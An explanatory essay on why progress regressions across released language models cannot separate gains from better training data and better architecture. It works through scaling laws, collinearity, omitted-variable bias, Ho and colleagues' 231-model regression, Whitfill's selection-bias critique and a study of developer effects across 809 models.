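# Why regressions across AI models cannot separate better training data from better architecture

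## What a progress regression measures and why its residual is ambiguous

Language models have improved partly because developers use more computation to train them and partly because they get more out of each unit of computation. Researchers try to separate the two with a progress regression, a statistical fit across many released models that relates each model's performance to its training computation and release date. The improvement over time that computation does not explain is the progress residual, usually called "algorithmic progress".

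A better architecture, a better training recipe or a better corpus can produce that residual. The architecture is the structure of the network, the recipe covers the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, initialization and similar choices, and the corpus is the text from which the model learns. New releases tend to change all three together, so a list of releases provides little evidence about which change produced the residual.

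### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average, over some text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of about 3.0, and at one in ten the loss is about 2.3. Some developers instead publish perplexity, the exponential of the loss (20 and 10 in these two cases). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text.

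Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterward, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's combined capability index. Many analysts therefore measure performance with benchmarks, which are sets of questions and tasks that developers use to test models.

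Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Because C already includes the amount of text but not its quality, "data" below refers mostly to quality, meaning which pages the developer kept, how it mixed them, and how much synthetic text it added.

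Loss falls with compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L is the reducible loss, the part of the loss above a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope −α, log L = log A − α log C. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), halving the error under the widely used "Chinchilla" scaling law takes about 90 times as much compute, which implies an α of log 2 / log 90, or about 0.154.

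They also show why benchmark results can follow the same line. If a question takes T tokens to answer and each token has a small chance of being wrong, roughly L, the error rate on the question is roughly L times T, so the logarithm of the error rate also falls linearly with log C. By transforming the scores suitably, an analyst can run much the same regression on benchmarks as on loss.

### From a date coefficient to a compute multiplier

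Now suppose that methods improve each year by a constant factor m, so that one FLOP spent after t years is worth m^t FLOP spent at the start. The product of this factor and actual compute is effective compute. Putting it into the scaling law in place of C gives

$$\log L = \log A - \alpha \log C - (\alpha \log m)\,t$$

and this is the simple progress regression. For model i, with an error term ε for everything particular to that model, an analyst fits

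$$\log L_i = a - \alpha \log C_i - \beta\,t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The coefficient β is the yearly fall in log loss at fixed compute. Since β = α log m, dividing by α and undoing the logarithm gives the compute multiplier per year:

$$m = e^{\beta/\alpha}$$

With α at 0.154, a β of 0.17 means a multiplier of about 3× a year, so a developer needs about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same loss. A β of 0.355 means a multiplier of 10×.

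In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) works through the same conversion with invented figures and no regression. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It then uses the 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the newer model, say 10²⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3×. The calculation would give the same gain whether the company had redesigned its network or cleaned its training text.

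The multiplier depends exponentially on β/α, so a modest error in the compute slope α becomes a large error in the multiplier. The β of 0.355 that gave 10× a year would give 19× if α were 0.12 and about 6× if α were 0.20. The compute slope is also hard to estimate because the largest training runs tend to be recent, so compute and date rise together across the sample. A regression can separate their effects only if the sample includes small models released late.

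The equation also assumes that a year's progress improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. An essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, discusses experiments in which this was not true. A modern transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older recurrent network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When gains grow with scale like this and training runs keep getting bigger, part of the date coefficient reflects more compute applied to an old invention rather than new methods.

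### How fast, and progress in what

Published estimates of the multiplier vary widely. In Epoch AI's collection of pretraining estimates, Ho and colleagues' 2024 regression and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 regression both give about 3× a year, while Scher's 2025 estimate has a median of 16×. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study gives 6× with its main method and 20× with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. The error bars across the collection run from about 1.1× to 300×. The essay's best guess, which also covers post-training, is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If the slope of 0.154 applied throughout, that interval would mean reducible loss falls by 10% to 45% a year at constant compute.

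Estimates of this kind need each model's training compute, release date, and some measure of its capability, but no information about its training corpus. The essay's author acknowledges a related simplification in one of his own papers, which assumed that progress depends only on time and so treated all laboratories as having equally good software on any given day.

The progress that the multiplier measures depends on how analysts define it. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", which covers better algorithms or better data, and calls the usual name "probably a bit of a misnomer". Fogelson and colleagues give algorithmic and data progress one shared growth factor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed for a given capability. As an illustration, they report that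 the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Under their definition, a cleaner corpus would raise algorithmic efficiency, but a later version of the model in the same paper treats data as a separate input to capability.

According to 机器之心's report of Kaplan's post, Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities, so much so that total training compute now reflects a model's ability far less well than its pretraining loss does. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But the report doesn't establish whether a better corpus counts as algorithmic progress. Kaplan mentions synthetic data as one of the things developers still use compute for, which shows only that data matters to the company. It is safest to read the claim as covering everything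 other than the FLOP of the training run, so it doesn't support the narrower claim that architectures drove the gains.

In an example from Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, although the two took the same amount of compute to train. Epoch AI uses the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models to estimate an improvement of 2× to 5× a year. The comparison controls for compute about as well as public records allow, but everything else changed between the two releases, including the training text.

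There are reasons to suspect that better training text produced much of the measured efficiency gain. If efficiency grew 10× a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's author doubts that algorithmic differences between the two models could explain that much. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and partly synthetic text. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, adds to the effect. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Analysts normally count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution is included in the residual as if it were an efficiency gain. However, the author is not wholly convinced by the data explanation, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and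 synthetic data still found very fast progress.

### Two architectures, two corpora, two releases

The simplest case of the problem has an old and a new architecture and an old and a new corpus, which makes four possible models. Suppose developers released only two of them, the old architecture trained on the old corpus and, some years later, the new architecture trained on the new corpus. Both used the same amount of training compute, but the new model performs as well as the old one would have with 8 times as much. The figures below are invented. Each row is a different account of what the four models would achieve, as a compute multiplier relative to the old release.

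| Account of the gain | Old architecture, old corpus (released) | New architecture, old corpus (never built) | Old architecture, new corpus (never built) | New architecture, new corpus (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from architecture | 1× | 8× | 1× | 8× |
| All from corpus | 1× | 1× | 8× | 8× |
| Some from each | 1× | 4× | 2× | 8× |
| Partly from the combination | 1× | 2× | 2× | 8× |

All four rows match the two released models exactly and differ only in the middle columns, where there are no observations. In the last row, each change alone is worth 2×, and a further 2× appears only when a developer makes both, for instance because the new architecture can exploit long documents that only the new corpus contains. The new architecture could even be worth half as much as the old, with a 16× gain from the corpus more than offsetting the loss.

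Training one of the missing models, the new architecture on the old corpus, would show the factor by which the architecture improves results on the old text. Dividing 8 by that factor would give the improvement from the new text with the new architecture. Testing for a joint effect would still require the fourth model, the old architecture on the new corpus, to show whether the new text helps the old architecture as much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained such missing combinations at small scale, but public release records seldom contain them.

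### Perfect collinearity

In regression terms, let x be 1 for a model with the new architecture and 0 otherwise, and let z do the same for the new corpus. Leaving joint effects aside, the logarithm of the compute multiplier is

$$\log m_i = a\,x_i + d\,z_i$$

where a is the effect of the architecture and d that of the corpus. In the released models x and z are always equal. Add any number k to a and subtract it from d, and every prediction stays the same. The data fix the sum a + d, here log 8, and say nothing at all about k. In the statistician's term, the sum is identified and its parts are not.

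Adding more models of the same two kinds, even a thousand at many levels of compute, would make the estimates of the compute slope and the total gain very precise but would not narrow the possible values of k. The software may hide this. Some programs drop one of the two variables and attribute the whole 8× gain to the other. Others return the solution with the smallest coefficients, which splits the logarithm of the gain evenly and gives each change about 2.8×. The program's convention determines the split, so different programs can give different answers from the same data.

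### Near collinearity

Suppose now that a few developers broke the pattern by putting a new architecture on an old corpus, or the reverse. The two variables are no longer identical, only strongly correlated, and the split becomes identified in principle. The price is precision. If r is the correlation between the two, the standard error of each coefficient is larger than it would be with uncorrelated variables by the factor

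$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-r^2}}$$

Correlation between two variables multiplies the standard errors of their coefficients by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 3.2 at r = 0.95 and about 7.1 at r = 0.99. With more than two variables, r² becomes the share of one variable's variance that all the others together can predict. The square of this multiplier, called the variance inflation factor, is how many times as many models an analyst would need to restore the lost precision, about 10 times as many at 0.95 and 50 times as many at 0.99. With a correlation of 0.99, a hundred models give about as precise an estimate of the split between the two variables' effects as two models would if the variables were uncorrelated.

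Suppose an analyst would estimate the corpus gain at 3×, with a 95% interval from 2.1× to 4.3×, if the variables were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the same estimate would have an interval from about 0.24× to 38×. That range includes both serious harm from the new corpus and a gain larger than all of the observed progress.

A regression can give a reasonable estimate of total software progress and still be useless for dividing it between corpus and architecture. When the two variables are highly correlated, a fit that overestimates the corpus effect underestimates the architecture effect by nearly the same amount, so the errors mostly cancel in the sum. For two variables on the same scale with a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference between their effects is about 14 times that of their sum.

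### A missing corpus variable

Most published progress regressions do not get as far as collinearity between architecture and corpus, because they contain no measure of corpus quality at all. Their problem is omitted-variable bias. Let q stand for corpus quality and suppose the true relation is

$$\log L = a - \alpha \log C - \beta t - \delta q + \varepsilon$$

where δ is the effect of quality and β is now the yearly effect of architecture and recipe alone. Corpora have improved over the years, and the developers of the largest models may also have had the best text. A second equation describes both tendencies, with v for whatever part of quality they do not predict:

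$$q = \pi_0 + \pi_C \log C + \pi_t\,t + v$$

Substituting for q shows what an analyst estimates who leaves it out:

$$\log L = (a - \delta\pi_0) - (\alpha + \delta\pi_C)\log C - (\beta + \delta\pi_t)\,t + (\varepsilon - \delta v)$$

The date coefficient is now β + δπ_t, where δπ_t is the bias. If α is 0.154, β is 0.10, δπ_t is 0.20, and quality is unrelated to compute, the regression yields 7.0× a year. This is the product of 1.9× from architecture and recipe and 3.7× from better text. The 7.0× figure is correct as a measure of total software progress, but wrong as a measure of how fast architectures improve.

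If better text also went into larger runs, even the estimated total is wrong. Setting δπ_C to 0.03 in the same example raises the compute slope to 0.184 and lowers the reported multiplier to 5.1×, although corpora improved no more slowly than before. The regression attributes part of the data's contribution to compute. A larger sample does not correct this either, because the estimates converge on the wrong values and their shrinking standard errors do not reflect the bias.

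A regression can leave out compute itself. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models against release date alone. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Each slope combines the growth of compute with every improvement in method. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so a larger share of code in the training data could also have steepened the line.

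Economists face a similar problem with the Solow residual. In 1957, Robert Solow subtracted the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of American output and attributed the rest to technical change. But the residual also included whatever the input statistics missed. If they counted hours of work and ignored schooling, a better-educated workforce looked like better technology. Similarly, if an analyst counts only tokens, a better-filtered corpus looks like a better algorithm. Growth accountants have the advantage that they can take the weights on capital and labour from each one's share of national income, whereas a progress regression usually has to estimate α from the same models that supply β.

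The natural fix, adding corpus quality to the regression, brings back the collinearity problem. One way to add it is to give each corpus its own constant, called a fixed effect. This separates corpus from architecture only where different architectures share a corpus. If every corpus in the sample was used with a single architecture, the collinearity is perfect, as in the two-by-two example. A numerical quality score avoids perfect collinearity, but it usually rises as architectures improve and over time, so the collinearity is still nearly perfect and the standard errors become large.

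A score also measures corpus quality imperfectly, and collinearity increases the resulting bias. Suppose the score's random error has a tenth of the variance of true quality, which would be very good for such a measure, and true quality has a correlation of 0.95 with architecture. The regression then estimates the corpus effect at only about half its real size and attributes nearly all of the rest to architecture, because the analyst measured architecture more accurately.

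## The regression on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023

Most later estimates of software progress build on or challenge a regression in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI or MIT. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of a little under 3× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the AI safety institute MIRI, treats this as the standard figure for the period but estimates progress of 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025.

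The main equation uses each model's size, the amount of text in its training corpus and its publication date. It has no variable for the architecture or for the quality of the text, so the date terms reflect improvements in either.

### The sample and the three test texts

The authors searched 226 papers and found about 410 models with a published perplexity. They also evaluated 25 models themselves. About 231 models had the test perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training-set size that the equation requires. The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, because a few papers would otherwise dominate (the paper on Meta's OPT models supplied 14). It also leaves out distilled models, which removes one way that better training data can look like a better algorithm.

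All the perplexities come from three benchmarks. Penn Treebank consists of newspaper articles, while WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles. The two WikiText benchmarks share the same test articles but differ in vocabulary and amount of training text. Researchers had used all three benchmarks for years, so a recurrent network from 2014 and a transformer from 2022 can have scores on the same test text.

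Each benchmark also comes with its own training text, about 1 million words for Penn Treebank, 2 million for WikiText-2 and 103 million for WikiText-103. Early researchers often trained a model on this text alone and tested it on the held-out part. Later ones usually trained on much larger collections first. The sample therefore mixes models trained on text very similar to the test with models trained mostly on other text.

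### The augmented scaling law

The equation starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which treats model size and data separately. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the floor on the loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{param}}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{data}}}$$

The middle term is the error that comes from having a finite model, and the last is the error that comes from having finite data. Ho and colleagues then let both shrink with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀. They also drop E, which their data could not pin down:

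$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{param}}}\,e^{-\alpha_{year}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{data}}}\,e^{-\beta_{year}(Y-Y_0)}$$

A model published a year later behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. Effective parameters grow at the rate α_year/α_param, and effective data at β_year/β_data. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

Ho and colleagues tried the simple progress regression, which uses only total compute and date, on this sample. It did badly, giving a compute exponent of just 0.004 and halving times of 1 to 5 months. One reason is that it treats parameters and data as interchangeable. It would predict the same performance for a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as for one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. Real models are less extreme, but the ratio of parameters to tokens in the sample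 still varies by more than five orders of magnitude.

### From the coefficients to a halving time

The preprint's estimates are 0.068 for α_param, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β_data and 0.036 for β_year. The halving time for data, meaning the time in which the data needed for a given result falls by half, is

$$T_D = \frac{0.040}{0.036}\,\ln 2 \approx 0.77 \text{ years}$$

or about 9 months. For parameters it is far longer:

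$$T_N = \frac{0.068}{0.004}\,\ln 2 \approx 11.8 \text{ years}$$

Rates add, so the halving time for compute is

$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.72 \text{ years}$$

This is about 8.7 months, or 2.6× a year. The published figure is 8.4 months because it is the median from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data (a bootstrap).

The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, and the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. These intervals describe different quantities. The narrower one comes from the authors' preferred equation, and the wider one combines results from many versions of the equation, so it also reflects doubt about which version is right. Between the two papers the authors checked their data again, corrected errors, and changed how they combined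 the versions. Here are the comparable figures, all with 95% intervals:

| Halving time of compute, in months | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Small differences in the halving time compound into very large differences in the total gain over a decade. Both papers put the gain between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000×, on top of a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute. That gain requires a halving time of about 7.5 months. The preprint's preferred figure of 8.4 months gives only 7,400×, and the ends of its interval give 190× and 17 million×. The authors warn that nothing in their sample directly shows a gain of even 10,000×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later tried to rebuild the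 22,000× from individual innovations.

The result also depends on how one counts data. Ho and colleagues use the size of the training set, although some early researchers trained on a small set hundreds of times. When Ho and colleagues instead counted every token seen, including repeats, the preprint's median fell to 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9. In the NeurIPS version, they counted tokens seen and assumed a single pass wherever a paper didn't report the number of passes, and the resulting interval included no progress.

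### Two date terms that trade off against each other

The estimates do not support the sharp division in the worked example, which seems to attribute nearly all progress to more efficient use of data and almost none to more efficient use of parameters. In the preprint, the 95% intervals are −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year, so neither differs significantly from zero. But the halving time for compute, which depends on both, is significant.

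This happens because the two estimates move in opposite directions. In resamples where α_year is high, β_year tends to be low. Write P for the parameter term of the equation and Q for the data term. Holding size and data fixed, the loss falls each year by

$$-\frac{dL}{dY} = \alpha_{year}\,P + \beta_{year}\,Q$$

If the ratio of P to Q were the same in every model, an analyst could raise α_year, lower β_year to match, and predict exactly the same losses. Only models with an unusual balance of size and data help to separate the two coefficients. Architecture and corpus are collinear in the same way, and in both cases the combined effect is much better estimated than its parts. The sum of α_year and β_year was positive in 95.2% of 1,000 resamples.

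Cross-validation also illustrates the problem. Each round left out one model, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. The table gives the lowest mean squared error each version of the equation reached in the preprint.

| What improves with time | Error on held-out models |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of both parameters and data | 0.0486 |
| Efficiency of data only | 0.0487 |
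| Efficiency of parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Nothing | 0.0631 |
| Loss at a given total compute (the simple regression) | 0.7205 |

Allowing for progress cuts the error by 23%, which is good evidence that newer models did better for their size and data. The predictions are almost the same whether the progress goes into the parameter term, the data term or both.

In the NeurIPS version, which uses the corrected data, the estimates shift further towards the data term. α_year is −0.001 and β_year is 0.038, and the 90% interval for β_year, from 0.017 to 0.082, no longer includes zero. "Data efficiency" in this equation means only that a newer model reached a given loss with fewer tokens. It rises both when developers clean their text and when a better network learns more from the same text, so these estimates don't show that better training text drove the progress.

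The equation's account of progress can stay the same even when the architecture changes. Ho and colleagues divide the improvement between pairs of models using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of introducing the factors. Between an LSTM from 2016 and a transformer from 2018, they attribute 79.3% of the improvement in the preprint to more parameters, none to more data, and 20.8% to better efficiency. The 20.8% comes entirely from the difference in publication dates. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM of the same size, published on the same day and trained on as much text, would give the same percentage.

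Across all the pairs, the paper concludes that scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The algorithms' share includes improvements in the quality of the training text.

### Constants for benchmarks, not for training corpora

The "dataset specific" constants in the preferred equation, A and B, vary with the test text, so they don't control for the training corpus. They take one pair of values for WikiText-103, another for WikiText-2 and a third for Penn Treebank. In the preprint's fit, the data term is about 19% larger on Penn Treebank than on WikiText-103 for a model of the same size, training data and date.

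Among models tested on WikiText-103, the regression gives the same constants to one trained only on the benchmark's own training text, one trained on web pages without Wikipedia, and one trained on a large collection that included Wikipedia. The training corpus could easily affect their scores, and a fixed effect for it would give each model a different constant.

An appendix to Ho and colleagues' paper cites a 2020 experiment that shows how much the choice of training data can matter. Gao, Biderman and colleagues used a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. When they added Wikipedia and other high-quality sources while keeping the amount of training text the same, perplexity on WikiText fell by about a third, from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the change of corpus had the same effect as nearly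 four years of progress.

The direction of the bias across the whole sample is harder to predict. Models trained only on a benchmark's training text had an advantage because that text closely resembles the test. Developers gave up some of this advantage when they moved to web text. GPT-2's corpus contained no Wikipedia pages, which made its results on WikiText worse. Later developers regained the advantage by including Wikipedia. A trend line through all these models could overstate or understate progress, depending on how many models of each kind there were and when they appeared.

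For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues went through the sample and sorted the models by whether they had trained on the benchmark's training text, its test text, or both:

- about 85% had trained on the training text but not the test text;
- about 2% had trained on neither;
- the rest, about 13%, had trained on both.

Refitting the equation to the 85% alone gave a halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6, close to the 6.1 months for the full sample. This makes it unlikely that test text leaking into the training corpora produced the trend. But the refit doesn't hold the corpus constant, because a model in the 85% may also have learned from any amount of other text. According to the same appendix, most of the models had pretrained on a larger collection. If so, at least a third of the sample must have learned from both the larger collection and the benchmark's training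 text. The paper gives no count of the models that learned from the benchmark's text alone.

### The transformer indicator

Ho and colleagues did try to measure the effect of one architecture. They added an indicator for transformers, which multiplies the predicted loss by a constant κ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{transformer} = \kappa \left( \frac{A}{N_{eff}^{\alpha_{param}}} + \frac{B}{D_{eff}^{\beta_{data}}} \right)$$

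Here N_eff and D_eff are the effective parameters and data, including the effect of the date. The fit uses 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In the preprint, a transformer's loss is 4.6% lower than that of another model with the same size, data and date. Loss falls so slowly with scale in the fitted equation that the other model would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up this small difference, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. With the corrected data in the NeurIPS version, this compute multiplier is 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

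These figures would measure the effect of architecture alone only if transformers and other models had otherwise similar corpora and training recipes, which they probably did not. Transformers appeared in 2017, and developers soon began to pretrain them on large web collections. Many developers also switched from whole words to word pieces around the time of the first GPT model. In an experiment the paper cites, this switch lowered the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged LSTM by about 30%. Transformers may also gain more from a long context, and the regression did not control for context length. The coefficient on the transformer indicator therefore includes the effects of anything that usually came with a transformer and is not already in the size, data and date terms.

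The paper does not break down its three categories of training exposure by architecture, so how closely exposure correlates with the transformer indicator is unknown, but the totals limit how strong the correlation could be. If the same percentages hold in the transformer fit, about 15% of the models fall outside the largest category. Even if all of these were transformers, the correlation between the two variables would be only about 0.47. That would widen the standard errors by about 13%, so the regression could have included both variables with little loss of precision. The more important distinction, between models that had pretrained on a large web collection and models that had not, could correlate much more strongly with the transformer indicator.

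The coefficients suggest that the regression has trouble separating the transformer from everything else. When the transformer indicator is added, the halving time implied by the preprint's point estimates falls from 8.7 months to about 5.7, mainly because the data exponent drops from 0.040 to 0.029. One would expect a longer halving time, since the date terms should shrink once the transformer has its own term. The preprint's estimate that the transformer accounts for about 20% of all algorithmic gains comes from dividing the logarithm of 7.2 by that of roughly 20,000. But the 7.2 comes from the equation with the indicator and the 20,000 from equations without it, so the percentage is not a share of one total.

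Ho and colleagues also tried holding the architecture roughly constant by dropping the transformers. The preprint's central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full sample, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. (A negative halving time means that models became less efficient.) With only about half of the sample left, the result is compatible with fast progress, no progress, or decline.

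### Better text or better use of text

Ho and colleagues ask whether data requirements fell because of better data or because of algorithms that use data better, and answer that this "is not a question that our model equips us to answer." They say their estimates cover both, and they leave the relative contributions to future research. Both improvements enter the equation only through the date, so a larger sample of the same kind would improve only the estimate of their combined effect.

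### Selection bias in the total

Even the estimate of the combined effect may be wrong, because the equation assumes that all developers are equally efficient on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If so, the estimated benefit of scale includes some of the benefit of better methods, or offsets it.

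Whitfill simplifies the problem by assuming a very large model and no floor, which leaves only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta_{data}\,(\ln D + \varepsilon) - \beta_{year}\,(Y - Y_0)$$

where ε is the developer's advantage over the average for that year. Whitfill calls it algorithmic quality, but in this equation it can equally be a better corpus. The regression leaves ε out. The quantity of interest is the rate of progress, g = β_year/β_data. Let s be the yearly growth of ln D along its trend, V the variance of ln D around that trend, and c the covariance between ln D and ε. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate ĝ is then

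$$\hat g - g = -(g+s)\,\frac{c}{V+c}$$

The theorem holds when data sets have grown over time, more data helps, progress is positive, and c is greater than −V. Under these conditions the error always has the opposite sign to c, so the regression understates progress if developers with better methods also used more data and overstates it if they used less. The same amount of selection causes a larger error when it is negative. For example, with invented values of 0.45 for g, 0.55 for s and 4 for V, the estimate is 0.25 when c is 1 and about 0.78 when c is −1.

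Effective data grows at the rate g through better methods and at the rate s through larger data sets, so log loss falls by β_data(g + s) a year. The regression matches this total with or without selection. But if selection makes the estimated data exponent too small, the regression attributes too little of the fall to larger data sets and too much to the date term.

Whitfill can argue for either sign of c. Developers with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive. But a developer with much better methods could release a leading model without using much data, and then c would be negative.

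To see how large the error might be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual data-set sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, gave each model a random advantage ε, and varied the correlation between ε and the amount of data. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. The second estimate implies a halving time of 9 months instead of the true value of about 18, and is close to the 9 months that the preprint's coefficients give for data. Whitfill cautions that the exact figures depend heavily on how much he let developers differ.

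### The gap between 0.04 and 0.37

The data exponent is evidence that the selection is real and negative. Ho and colleagues estimate β_data at about 0.04. The controlled experiments behind the Chinchilla law, which varied model size and data but kept the methods the same, give about 0.37. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β_data, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the regression may overstate progress by a factor of about nine. One of the regression's authors, writing for Epoch AI, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

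The factor of nine is probably too high, because it accounts only for the error in β_data, and in Whitfill's model selection distorts β_year as well. The two results of his simulation imply that data sets in the sample grew by about 0.95 a year in log terms, or 2.6×. With growth that fast, a true exponent of about 0.08 would be enough for larger data sets to explain the entire fall in loss. An exponent of 0.37 would mean that methods had become much worse since 2012, which is not credible, so selection can't explain the whole gap, at least in this simplified model. The estimate is still fragile, because by the same arithmetic, if selection had merely halved the exponent, almost no progress would be left.

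Ho and colleagues noticed the gap themselves and attribute it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Across much of that range, the Chinchilla curve has nearly the same slope as an older scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, even though the exponents being compared are about 0.3 for Chinchilla and 0.048 for the older law. The curves separate clearly only at smaller and larger scales, where the sample has few models. If they are right, the low exponent describes the middle of the curve reasonably well and provides little evidence about selection.

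The missing floor probably contributes too. The Chinchilla exponents describe only the reducible part of the loss, which lies above the floor, while a regression without a floor fits the total loss. For example, if the loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.7, an exponent of 0.37 for the reducible part becomes a slope of about 0.16 for the total. The authors give this explanation little weight because adding a floor to the equation left the exponents almost unchanged. But their fit estimated the floor for WikiText-103 at essentially zero, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

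The reliability of the progress estimate depends heavily on why the data exponent is low. A missing floor shrinks the date coefficient and the data exponent by the same proportion, so their ratio, and therefore the halving time, stays about the same. Selection changes the ratio, so if selection lowered the exponent, the estimated halving time is probably seriously biased. The sample doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

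The training corpus could itself cause negative selection. Many of the smallest training sets in the sample are the benchmarks' own training texts, which closely resemble the test text, while the largest are web collections that resemble it less. Models with little data would then do better than their token counts suggest, which would lower the estimated data exponent and raise the apparent rate of progress. In the NeurIPS version, the exponent is 0.030 for the full sample and 0.037 for the 85% of models that had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text. The exponent rises as expected, but the difference is small, and the comparison is a weak test because many of those models may have learned from web text too.

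Whitfill recommends using either experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates progress from the Llama model families.

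## Release-date and developer effects across 809 models

Ho and colleagues' regression treats all developers as equally efficient on a given date, the assumption Whitfill criticises. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) relax this assumption by giving each major developer its own constant. Their sample has 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that compute drives most progress at the frontier, but that some developers get far more out of the same compute than others.

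The regression still has no variable for the training corpus or the architecture. Their effects are now spread over several terms, and each term combines the two.

### The equation and its variance shares

Performance is the score y on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, corrected for guessing. The regression uses the log-odds of this score:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

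Here c is training compute, δ is a constant for each release period, ν is a constant for each developer or developer group, and ε is the residual. The first period ends in September 2023, the second runs from October 2023 to June 2024, and the third runs from July 2024 to March 2025. Ten developers have their own constants, and the rest are grouped as small, medium or large. The small developers are the comparison group.

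The estimate of β_c is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, for example from a score of 30% to about 49%. As in the simple progress regression, dividing another coefficient by β_c gives the logarithm of a compute multiplier, here to base 10.

Developer constants deal with part of Whitfill's objection. If a company always has better methods and always trains smaller models, its constant absorbs the advantage, so the advantage doesn't distort the compute slope. But the constant can't absorb the effect of a company's decision to spend more on one model because that model's methods look promising.

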